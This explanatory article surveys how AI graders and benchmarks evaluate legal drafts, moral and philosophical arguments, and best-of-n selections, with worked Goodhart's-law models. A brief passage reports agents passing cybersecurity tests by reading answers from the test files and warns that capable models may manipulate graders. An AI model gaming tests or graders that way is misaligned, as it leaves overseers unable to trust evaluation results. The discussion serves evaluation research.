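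The grader and the experts also differed most over the results. The experts gave the three models an average of 5.8 for this task and the grader gave them 4.1, although the grader's figure covers all 500 cases. Li and colleagues suggest that experts understand the context of legal provisions better, while the grader can only compare a draft with its reference.

### Exam answers with the facts supplied

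Nagl and colleagues checked their AI grader on individual texts, which is much more informative. They used 45 answers to 15 case problems in German law. For each problem, one person wrote an answer alone, another wrote one with AI help, and an AI wrote the third. Three people marked each answer without knowing where it came from, and GPT-5.4-mini marked it using the same rubric and a reference solution.

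The AI grader's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human mark. Cohen's kappa for agreement on whether an answer should pass was 0.60, well above chance. The grader was off by an average of 10.8 points out of 100, while the highest and lowest of the three human marks were typically 23.9 points apart. If human marks follow a bell curve, that spread means a single marker is usually about 11 points away from the average of many, so by this measure the AI grader did about as well as one person.

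The grader also marked down long answers that applied the law poorly, a common fault in AI writing. Answers from the strongest models sometimes ran to more than 2,000 words and still earned no more than half marks for applying the law to the facts, so the grader was evidently not just rewarding length.

The AI grader did worse on AI-written answers, which matter most for a benchmark of AI systems. Its correlation with human marks on these answers was 0.64. Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the grader could replace any of their five blind markers, by checking whether it matched the other markers' grades about as well as that person did. It could replace three of the five on human-written answers, but none on AI-written ones. There were only 15 fully AI-written answers, so the exact numbers are very uncertain, but all six AI graders they tried showed the same drop.

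Some of the remaining disagreement was about answers that took a different approach from the reference solution. An examiner can accept this if most students take the expected approach. It would be a more serious fault in grading court judgments, because good lawyers often reason differently about difficult cases.

Exams also leave out the shopkeeper's problem of deciding whom to believe, because the question states the facts. German students learn to put the conclusion after the reasoning, whereas courts begin with the result. Of the rubric's 100 points, 90 are for steps in the students' method. Nagl and colleagues say their grader is not validated for use in legal practice.

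### Choosing between drafts

Both of these graders gave each text a mark. In comparative judgment, a grader instead chooses the better of two texts. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods directly in JudgmentBench. Its 30 tasks are typical of the work at large American law firms, such as explaining a court order, drafting an email to a client or revising a contract clause. Despite its name, the benchmark contains no court judgments.

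To find out which method measures quality better, the researchers needed drafts whose quality they already knew. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 drafts of each task at each of three levels, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts differed only in the level of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance requested. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work.

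Then 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, assessed the drafts. For each task, a lawyer received one draft from each level. The lawyer either scored all three using a rubric experts had written for that task, or picked the better draft in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. In total, the lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 choices.

The choices work out at 17 for each pair of levels on each task. To turn them into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula from 1952. It gives every level a strength, θ, and assumes that the chance of a reader preferring level *i* to level *j* is

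P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Suppose the strengths are 0.6 for excellent, 0 for good and −0.6 for intermediate. Then a lawyer should prefer the excellent draft to the good one about 65% of the time, and to the intermediate one about 77% of the time. In practice, a computer works backwards from the lawyers' choices to find the strengths that make those choices most probable.

The formula depends only on the differences between strengths, so the researchers fix their sum at zero. Three excellent drafts could therefore receive the same strengths as three useless ones.

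Comparisons did much better than rubrics at recovering the intended order:

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlation of 0.908 and the 66.9% figure come from the same choices. A single lawyer picked the intended draft only about two times in three. But if 17 lawyers choose independently and each has a 67% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The high correlation therefore reflects the combined judgment of a panel, and the lower number is the better guide for anyone who plans to ask one lawyer.

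A bigger panel helps only if the rubric already tends to favour the better draft, and these rubrics barely did. When Yang and colleagues compared drafts on one criterion at a time, both drafts earned the same points in about three quarters of the comparisons. Between excellent and intermediate drafts, the excellent one earned more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

Experts wrote these rubrics for each task and other experts reviewed them, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Different rubrics might still do better. In the five rubrics that the researchers examined closely, 80% of the items concerned one of the six qualities in the prompt, and most of those items concerned completeness.

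### How much of the advantage was length?

The excellent drafts were the longest, typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. In 99.3% of the pairs the lawyers compared, the draft meant to be better was also longer, so a program that only counted words would have put far more pairs in the intended order than the lawyers did.

To test this, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to return. They kept the excellent drafts but had Claude rewrite the weaker ones to be longer. Across 300 comparisons, the share of choices favouring the excellent draft fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

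A simple model separates the effect of length, L, from the effect of everything else, Q. It assumes that being longer helped the excellent drafts as much as being shorter later hurt them:

50 + Q + L = 70.3 

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 points of the lawyers' original 20.3-point advantage over chance, or about 66%. With only 12 lawyers, the true share could plausibly be from about 44% to 94%.

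This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer memo may cover more of what the client needs, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker drafts as well as lengthened them. But the model implies that lawyers would prefer the excellent draft only 57% of the time if length were balanced. The figure for the rubrics was 54% without any such adjustment, so the real advantage of comparison may be fairly small.

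Lawyers with 20 or more years in practice chose the draft that was meant to be better 55.7% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with up to seven years. This is another reason to doubt the intended order, although the senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be chance. Another possible explanation is that senior lawyers care less about length, in which case the intended order would be a poor guide to what they consider good work.

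### AI graders on the same drafts

GPT-5.4 evaluated the same drafts by both methods. Its rankings had an average rank correlation with the lawyers' of 0.200 using rubrics and 0.375 using comparisons, both too low for it to replace the lawyers. The rubric correlation could hardly have been high, because the lawyers' own rubric scores barely distinguished the three levels.

When GPT-5.4 used the rubrics, it tended to reverse the intended ranking of the drafts (correlation −0.250). It gave the excellent drafts more points for what they included (10.3 on average, compared with 9.4 for the intermediate ones), but it also deducted more for faults (3.0 compared with 1.9). A longer draft has more room for errors, and the "excellent" drafts may really have contained more mistakes. If so, a client might reasonably prefer a shorter one.

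Yang and colleagues tried eight AI graders in all, and each recovered the intended order better by comparison. These are the shares of pairs that the lawyers and five of the graders put in that order:

| Grader | Comparisons | Rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
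| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |

We can't tell how much of Claude Opus 4.8's 89% comes from careful reading and how much from favoring long drafts, because the researchers ran the reversed-length test only with people. The model may be a far better reader than the average lawyer, as its score suggests, since it can read a long document closely without getting tired. But the word-counting program would beat it too.

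Four of the five AI graders did worse than a coin toss when using expert-written rubrics. This is worrying because developers use rubrics of this general kind both to grade models and to reward them in training.

### Ten out of ten for the wrong decision

A constructed example shows how a rubric can prefer the wrong judgment even when the grader applies every line correctly. In the shopkeeper's case, suppose the file contains an invoice which shows that the agent paid a roofer to inspect the shop's roof in April. The agent has sworn that nobody mentioned a leak until June. Two AI systems draft a judgment, and a grader marks both with this rubric:

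| Criterion (one point each) | Draft A | Draft B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifies the parties and their claims | 1 | 1 |
| Sets out the history of the proceedings | 1 | 0 |
| Summarises each witness's evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Lists the documents in evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Gives reasons for believing or disbelieving the agent | 1 | 1 |
| Quotes the repair clause correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Applies the clause to the facts found | 1 | 1 |
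| Answers the losing side's main argument | 1 | 1 |
| Deals with interest and legal costs | 1 | 0 |
| States the result clearly | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

Draft A accepts the evidence of the agent, who gave calm and consistent answers. It finds that the landlord first heard of the leak in June and rejects the claim for stock that rain ruined in May. It answers the shopkeeper's main argument by noting that the shopkeeper kept no record of any report in March. It lists the invoice but does not address why the agent was paying for a roof inspection in April.

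Draft B addresses this question. It notes that the agent had no explanation for the invoice, concludes that the agent knew about the leak by early April at the latest, and awards the shopkeeper the value of the stock. It omits the history of the proceedings, interest and costs. An official could add those in ten minutes, while Draft A's mistake would make the shopkeeper lose the case.

It would be better to fail any draft that misses the contradiction between the invoice and the agent, whatever its other points, than to add an eleventh criterion for noticing it. If that criterion were worth one point, Draft A would still win by 10 to 9. It would have to be worth at least three for Draft B to come out ahead.

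But someone can write that criterion only after reading the file and deciding that the agent isn't telling the truth. By then they have done the hardest part of the judge's work, and the grader only checks whether the draft reaches the same conclusion. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark from old cases, provided the person was right about them, but a court with a new case has no such criterion to give the grader.

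Comparing the two drafts would probably help, because Draft B points out what Draft A missed. A grader that read only Draft A, without the case file, would have no reason to doubt the agent. But a grader that favors thoroughness might still prefer Draft A for its extra sections. If both drafts had overlooked the invoice, the grader would still have picked one as better, and the shopkeeper would have lost under either.

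## Can an argument be graded when nobody can check its conclusion?

The shopkeeper's case had a right answer, and an invoice in the file showed whether the agent knew about the leak in April. Philosophers rarely have such decisive evidence. Nobody can look up whether utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever brings about the most well-being, is true. Strategists can't rerun history to see whether a treaty would have prevented a war, and nobody can check a forecast of the world in 2060 until then. Experts in these fields don't even agree on a method for settling their questions.

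### Most moral tests mark the verdict

A benchmark builder can still get a score by collecting people's verdicts and using them as the answer key. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the model's verdicts, such as whether an action was right or wrong. 52 of the papers compared the verdicts with a reference answer, and only 33 asked for a justification.

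Suppose a test question is whether Anna may miss lunch with a friend to drive an injured stranger to hospital. One model answers yes because the stranger's need is more urgent, and another answers yes because promises to friends don't count. Both answers match the answer key, but the second model's reasoning would lead to bad advice about most other promises.

Grading against an answer key can also penalise reasonable dissent. Snoswell and colleagues point out that reasonable people can reach different moral verdicts, so there may be no single correct one. Only 10 of the 69 papers checked whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of its match with a reference answer.

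Nearly all the papers also presented cases with the morally relevant facts already picked out, much like the paragraphs in our legal benchmark. The reviewers counted one paper in which the model had to find those facts in a raw stream of information, and three that tested whether it could tell when it needed to ask for more. Newer tests may do better, since the searches ended in July 2025 and papers had begun to examine justifications more often by then.

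### Marking the argument instead

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call questions "conceptual" when they have no accessible answer and no accepted method, but people can make progress on them by arguing. They propose grading the arguments rather than the conclusions. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it gives no sensible advice when the amount of well-being is infinite. If Alice has already said she is discussing only finite cases, Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant, and supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can agree on that.

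Each item in the dataset pairs a position with a critique of it. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on its strength, correctness and clarity, how central its target is to the position, how much of it is padding, and whether it sticks to one issue, then give it an overall score. Rating a short item takes 5 to 15 minutes.

One position is that a moral duty can be derived from facts alone, as in this argument: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

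According to the first critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is an ordinary fact about her. According to another critique, the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. That critique received 0.95, 1 and 1. The raters could tell these critiques apart without a general theory of how facts relate to duties.

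Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique a score of 0.9 and called it excellent, which was one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset. The model wrote that the premise describes a belief, but still concluded that the "ought" inside that belief makes the argument fail.

### What eight hours of discussion settled

To see how much people agree about arguments, Cooper and colleagues had four to six raters mark the same 52 critiques separately, then spend seven or eight hours discussing them. They told the raters to change a mark only in response to a reason, not just because others disagreed.

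On a measure that combines the separate marks, each rater's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13. After the discussion, the ratings differed from it by 0.06 to 0.07. Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read the position or the critique differently, or expected different amounts of detail. Only three disagreements remained large at the end.

In the most encouraging result, raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was, even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. The method needs this kind of agreement. But this was only one critique, and the raters were the researchers and two people they thank for helpful discussions. Cooper and colleagues say other raters might have produced different results.

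A grade can also depend on the rater's view of the disputed question. One position holds that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique of this position notes that the selected child would not otherwise have existed, and relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find this view attractive at first, but it has well-known problems. A rater who counts those problems against the critique will grade it lower than one who doesn't, and how much they should count is a large part of the original dispute.

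### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The same group has since made the dataset part of a larger benchmark. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe three tests that they combine into one score:

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMCA | Marks arguments against positions | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences that ought to fit together | 20% | 100 |
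| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions about decision theory | 20% | 100 |

LMCA is the enlarged dataset of critiques, with 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. DTBench has 407 questions about situations in which, for example, someone has accurately predicted the model's choice, or the model is dealing with a copy of itself. Philosophers disagree about what to do in such cases, but a question about what a particular theory recommends can still have a right answer. The index leaves out another 130 questions that measure which approach a model favours.

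The ceiling for the whole index is the weighted average of the three ceilings, 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, so newer models have probably beaten that score. Anthropic, which makes Claude, collaborated on the index with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

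LMCA's ceiling is below 100 because human ratings contain errors and personal quirks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall marks and the average of the experts' marks, multiplied by 100. An ideal rater would reach a correlation of about 0.85, or a score of 85, so a model that scored 95 would have to be matching noise in the experts' marks. Squaring the correlation shows that roughly 72% of the variation in those marks follows what an ideal rater would say, and the rest is noise.

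A correlation is also unaffected by constant errors. If a model rated every argument 0.2 too high, its LMCA score would be the same.

### Whose idea of a good argument?

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. Since there are 2,140 ratings, at most 679 arguments, fewer than half, can have had a second rater. In the 2025 version, Caspar Oesterheld's marks on 209 critiques differed from Cooper's by 0.139 on average, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model at the time. Cooper's marks evidently reflect more than personal taste. But the two researchers work closely together and may share habits of thought that neither would notice.

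Such habits could matter a great deal in ethics. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, suggests that there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral ideas to unfamiliar cases. People may reasonably want an AI to extend them as they would themselves, and they may differ in how they would do it. If so, a high LMCA score shows that a model reasons as these raters do, and someone from another philosophical tradition could fairly ask why these raters' reasoning is the standard.

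A model might also score well without following the arguments. In the 2025 version, critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, and long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspected that a model could do well "in meaningless ways" by picking up on these differences. Their raters couldn't see who had written a critique but could often guess.

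LMCA currently tests only whether a model can recognise a good argument, so a model that couldn't write one could still get full marks. Many people who can recognise a good argument struggle to write one. Cooper and colleagues have tried asking one model to write a new argument against a position and a second model to mark it, using human ratings of earlier arguments as examples. They report that the marks are fairly accurate and hope to add this test to the index.

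### Consistency without an answer key

ACCoRD asks separate copies of a model for related probabilities and checks whether the answers obey the laws of logic, so it needs no expert opinion about the conclusions. For instance, the probability of A can't be lower than the probability of "A and B", because A is true whenever both are true.

Let A be "most legal advice in 2040 comes from AI" and B be "there are half as many solicitors". A model says that A has a probability of 30%, while "A and B" has a probability of 40%. We can't know the right figures yet, but changing both answers to 35% is certain to improve them. One common way to score a forecast is to take the difference between each probability and what happened (1 if the claim came true, 0 if it didn't), square it, and add up the squares. Lower is better:

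| What happens by 2040 | Score for 30% and 40% | Score for 35% and 35% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is false | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| A is true, B is false | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| A and B are both true | 0.850 | 0.845 |

The second forecast scores better in every row, so anyone can identify the first as a mistake without waiting for the outcome. This makes consistency checks particularly useful for long-range forecasts. But the guaranteed gain can be tiny, as the first and last rows show.

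A consistent forecast can also be much worse than an inconsistent one. Suppose another model assigns 95% to A and 90% to "A and B". These forecasts pass the consistency check, but if A is false, the model's score is 1.71, nearly seven times as bad as the inconsistent model's 0.25. Someone who is certain of every detail of a coherent conspiracy theory would also pass. Cooper and colleagues therefore give more weight to failing the check than to passing it, and treat inconsistency as a sign that we shouldn't, by default, trust a model's reasoning on those questions.

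ACCoRD contains close to 14,000 checks written by models. The index uses only the 567 that the researchers verified themselves.

### A grader that accepts too much

Philosophers have tested definitions with counterexamples since Plato. In the *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice means paying back debts, and Socrates asks about a friend who lends you a weapon, goes mad and wants it back. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models do the same in *The Counterexample Game*. One copy of a model gives a counterexample to a simple definition, another repairs the definition, and the process repeats.

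The researchers started with the definition "A game is an activity done for fun." A model offered a counterexample, a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. Five human experts (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) accepted it, and so did an AI grader, Claude Opus 4.5. A later counterexample described children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Opus accepted it and appealed to developmental psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five humans said that make-believe without rules isn't a game.

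This was typical. Across 60 counterexamples, the humans accepted an average of 32% and Opus accepted 60%. The published figures imply the following breakdown of the 300 human verdicts:

| | Human accepts | Human rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus accepts | 84 | 96 |
| Opus rejects | 12 | 108 |

A human agreed with 90% of Opus's rejections of counterexamples but rejected 53% of the counterexamples it accepted. Its rejections were therefore quite informative, but its approval was weak evidence that a counterexample was valid.

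An ordinary validation could easily have missed this. The humans agreed with one another only weakly, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.27 across the ten pairs of people, while Opus's average kappa with the same people was 0.33. A builder who checked only whether the AI agreed with experts as well as they agreed with each other would have approved a grader that accepted counterexamples almost twice as often as they did. Opus may have been more generous because it had also written the counterexamples it was grading, but the study doesn't include another AI grader that could settle whether it was.

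Drucker and Mahowald also ran the game for 50 rounds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash taking turns at random. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its accuracy, as rated by Opus, rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%.

The accuracy ratings hardly moved, and the longer definitions read like lists of special cases, so the fall probably doesn't mean that the definitions had become too good to attack. If a counterexample is wrong, the next model fixes a fault that didn't exist and makes the definition longer without improving it. In separate games that Opus played alone, the definition of "expert" kept gaining and losing the requirement that an expert understands principles, about four times per game.

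The evidence that the definitions stopped improving also comes from Opus, which we have just seen is lenient. Some philosophers also doubt that words like "game" have exact definitions. If they don't, even a perfect player would run out of improvements. Drucker and Mahowald didn't ask people to play 50 rounds, so we don't know whether humans would do better in one sitting.

### Weak, or just hard to mark?

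Many researchers believe that AI is worse at work that is hard to check. This is plausible because training depends on reliable feedback, which is plentiful for mathematics and code but scarce for philosophy. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026 that AI agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts". As Cooper and colleagues quote it, the report also found agents exceptionally strong where it takes little effort to verify progress and try many approaches.

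The belief that AI is relatively weak at conceptual reasoning is common even among people who disagree about how to respond. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) opposes efforts to improve this reasoning and argues that the weakness is a large part of what keeps current systems safe. This shows what people in the field assume, but it isn't further evidence that the weakness exists.

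Comparing benchmark scores can't settle the matter either, since 73.6 on the index and 80% on a coding benchmark aren't on the same scale. Comparing how far models fall short of experts on each kind of work would be fairer.

Some of GPT-5's apparent shortfall comes from the human marks it is compared with. In the exercise with 52 critiques, GPT-5's marks differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.206 and from the final average of all the raters by 0.169. The model's measured error fell by nearly a fifth when the human marks became more careful, though averaging several people's marks would produce some of that improvement anyway.

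Coarse marking can hide progress too. Suppose a journal editor receives a paper from each new model and rejects them all. The first papers were nonsense and the latest need only another month's work, but the editor's record shows only rejections. The index gives partial credit, and it shows steady improvement that accept-or-reject marking would have missed.

Other evidence points to a real weakness. A model whose probabilities contradict each other has made a mistake, whoever is marking. Opus 4's error about Aunt Dahlia wasn't a matter of taste either, because anyone who rereads the premise can see it. If the models' marks had contained insights that Cooper missed, reading them should have helped her double-check her own, but she found that it added little to checking again.

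Cooper and colleagues also compared versions of the same model with and without extended step-by-step reasoning, which companies train mainly on mathematics and code. The extra reasoning sometimes made models slightly better at judging critiques and sometimes made them worse. The researchers' best guess is that skills learned on easily checked problems didn't carry over to philosophical ones. But models that were better in general were usually better at judging critiques too.

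The newest models in these comparisons date from 2025. Models have improved since, and in August 2026 the researchers expected LMCA to start reaching its ceiling in about a year. After that, a model that disagrees with the raters might be wrong or might have detected something they missed, and its score will be the same either way. The raters could tell which of their own disagreements were mistakes only by explaining their reasons to one another, which took a full working day for 52 critiques.

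## Why can the top-scoring output be a poor one?

Developers use graders to choose among outputs as well as to mark them. A law firm's AI system might draft 100 letters to the shopkeeper, have a grader score them all, and send only the highest-scoring one. Researchers call this best-of-n selection, where n is the number of drafts. A company that tries 100 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest benchmark score does much the same thing.

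When the firm sends only the top-scoring letter, some of the grader's mistakes matter more than others. Underrating a mediocre letter doesn't matter, but overrating a letter may make it the one the client gets.

### The best of 100 drafts

Suppose that each draft has a true quality Q and that the grader gives it a score

S = Q + E,

where E is the grader's error. Quality is measured in standard deviations from the average draft, so 0 is average and a draft at 2 is better than about 98% of the others. Suppose also that quality and error both follow a bell curve, and that the error is independent of quality, so the grader is no more likely to overrate a bad draft than a good one.

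Let r be the correlation between score and quality. Under these assumptions, scores have a standard deviation of 1/r, and each extra point of score means r² extra points of quality on average. If Mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, the top score averages Mₙ/r, so the winner's expected quality is

r² × Mₙ/r = r × Mₙ

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula Mₙ ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ for the expected maximum. For 100 drafts, the exact value is 2.51. If r is 0.76, as it was for the AI grader that marked German law answers, the top-scoring draft's expected quality is 0.76 × 2.51 = 1.91.

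The winner's score averages 2.51/0.76 = 3.30, which is 1.39 points above the letter's average quality of 1.91. The score is too high because a draft usually needs some luck to come first out of 100. A quality of 1.91 is still better than about 97% of drafts, so the firm did well to choose by score. If it knows r, it can correct the exaggeration by multiplying every score by r², or 0.58, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

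The noise makes it hard to choose among the best drafts. In this model, the correlation between score and quality is only about 0.34 among drafts scoring in the top 1%. Similarly, AlpacaEval ranked models well overall but did little better than chance on pairs with nearly equal scores.

More drafts never hurt here, but each additional draft helps less. Going from 100 drafts to 1,000 raises the winner's expected quality from 1.91 to 2.46. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the expected maximum can't exceed √(2 ln n), which grows very slowly with the number of drafts, n.

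### One draft in 200

In a variant of this constructed example, one draft in 200 is flawed, with a quality of −2 but a score that is always 6. It might be a letter that repeats the wording of every line in the rubric but gives the shopkeeper dangerous advice. An ordinary draft has less than a 1 in 300,000 chance of scoring above 6, so when a flawed draft appears, it almost always has the top score.

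The chance that at least one appears among n drafts is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. For 100 drafts, that is 39.4%. The winner's expected quality is then

0.606 × 1.91 + 0.394 × (−2) ≈ 0.4

The same calculation for other numbers of drafts gives:

| Drafts | Winner's expected quality without the flaw | Chance that a flawed draft appears | Winner's expected quality with the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.2 | 5% | 1.0 |
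| 20 | 1.4 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 39% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 99% | −2.0 |

The firm does best with about 20 drafts. With about 140, picking the top-scoring draft is no better than picking one at random, and with 1,000 the firm nearly always sends a terrible letter. The top-scoring draft's average score keeps rising as drafts are added, so someone watching only the scores would think the extra drafts were helping.

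The flaw only slightly lowers the correlation between score and quality, which is the usual measure of a grader. Quality times score averages 1 for ordinary drafts and −2 × 6 = −12 for flawed ones, so the overall average is 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × (−12) = 0.935. Dividing this by the standard deviations of quality (1.007) and score (1.379) gives a correlation of about 0.67, down from 0.76 without the flaw. A builder who measured the correlation on 100 drafts could easily get 0.67 by chance even if the true figure were 0.76.

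A validation sample of 100 drafts would also have a 61% chance of containing no flawed draft. The German law grader was checked on 45 answers, and a sample of that size would miss such a flaw 80% of the time. The builder would need about 600 drafts to have a 95% chance of including at least one flawed one. A firm that generates 100 drafts for each client, however, would send a flawed letter to 39% of its clients.

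### How rare is too rare to matter?

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Whether or Where*. If a grader's fault affects only a share δ of outputs, all at the very top of the scores, it has little effect on which output wins until n is close to 1/δ, which is 200 for our flaw. A firm that tested its system with 10 drafts per client and saw good results would therefore have learned little about how it performs with 1,000.

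The flawed scores don't have to be off the scale either. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) constructs an example with only five possible outputs, in which quality and score both run from 0 to 1:

| Output | How often it appears | True quality | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
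| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The grader is nearly right about the three common outputs, which make up 96% of the total. An output picked at random has an average quality of 0.31. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight raises the average to 0.68, because that output is usually c. With 100 outputs the average falls to 0.29, and with many more it approaches 0.10, the quality of e.

Wahi also tries a grader that overrates the most common output, a, at 0.90. With this grader, picking the higher-scoring of just two outputs reduces average quality from 0.31 to 0.18. This fault does more immediate damage, but it is much easier to find, because half of any validation sample would show it.

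### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Noise and rare flaws are two of the ways in which aiming at a score can separate it from quality. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional failure comes from choosing by an imperfect measure, which favours lucky errors as well as quality. The best of 100 drafts in the first model is an example, since it scored 3.30 but had a quality of 1.91.
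- Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down at the extremes. A grader might learn from letters of one to three pages that longer ones are better, then give top marks to a letter of 40 pages.
- Causal failure happens when someone changes the measure without changing what made it a good sign. An example is training a model to mention the landlord's duty to repair in every letter.
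- Adversarial failure needs someone with a different goal. A pupil who wants a high mark might end a weak story with praise from made-up experts, as No More Marking did to test its AI grader.

The flawed letter that scores 6 is an extremal failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as selection gets stronger. In a regressional failure, the highest-scoring draft is still the best choice, and multiplying its score by r² corrects it. This is so mild by comparison that *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether it belongs under Goodhart's law.

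Extremal and causal failure are easy to confuse when the measure is length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a grader may learn to reward length itself, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses as an example of causal failure. Picking the longer of two ordinary answers may still be sensible, because it may well be the more informative one, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative.

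The same paper expected no adversarial failure in its experiments because its models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. It warned that more capable models might do so. Agents have since passed cybersecurity tests by reading the answers from the tests' own files.

### Errors with heavy tails

In the first model, very large errors were extremely rare. If a grader's errors follow a standard bell curve, an error above 20 is about three billionths as likely as one above 19. Extreme values are much more common in some quantities, such as stock-market returns. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value rises. If that chance is inversely proportional to the cube of the value, for example, an error above 20 is 86% as likely as one above 19.

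How much a very high score reveals about quality depends on how the grader's errors are distributed. Suppose a draft scores 20. It could be an average draft, with quality 0 and an error of 20, or a better one, with quality 1 and an error of 19. If errors follow a bell curve, an error of 19 is far more likely than an error of 20, so the score is strong evidence of quality. If errors are heavy-tailed, the two are almost equally likely, so the score provides almost no evidence about which draft it is.

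Gui and colleagues work out what happens as the number of drafts grows without limit. They assume that quality has an upper and a lower bound and that errors are independent of it:

| Distribution of errors | Winner's expected quality as n grows |
| --- | --- |
| Bell curve | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Exponential tail | Levels off above the average |
| Power law | Eventually returns to the average |

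El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, obtained similar results for quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. Under power-law errors, the winner's quality rises and then falls as selection increases, so selecting past the peak loses some of the earlier gain.

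Selecting the top-scoring output can still work when the errors have a heavy tail, because quality can have one too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the highest scores become an excellent guide to quality. Research ideas might meet this condition, if a few are worth thousands of ordinary ones.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, allow quality to be unbounded. They prove that if we keep only the outputs that score above a threshold, their average quality falls back to the average of all outputs as the threshold rises. The proof assumes that errors are independent of quality and meet a condition slightly stronger than having heavy tails, and that quality has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the errors. But when errors are independent of quality and have light enough tails, they prove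 that strong enough selection can raise average quality as high as one likes, provided quality has no upper limit.

Independent errors can make selecting by score as ineffective as picking at random, but they can't make it worse than that. Every draft's error comes from the same distribution, so a better draft is at least as likely as a worse one to reach whatever score it needs to win. The flawed letters did worse than random picks only because the grader's huge errors always favoured bad advice.

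### When the grader is least reliable about bad work

A grader's errors can depend on a draft's quality even if the grader doesn't favour bad drafts on average. The errors may just vary more at some levels of quality than at others. Gui and colleagues consider this case, with normally distributed errors that average zero at every level. As the number of drafts, n, grows, the quality of the top-scoring draft approaches the level at which the errors vary most. If they vary most for poor drafts, a poor draft eventually gets the top score, even though the grader underrates poor drafts as often as it overrates them.

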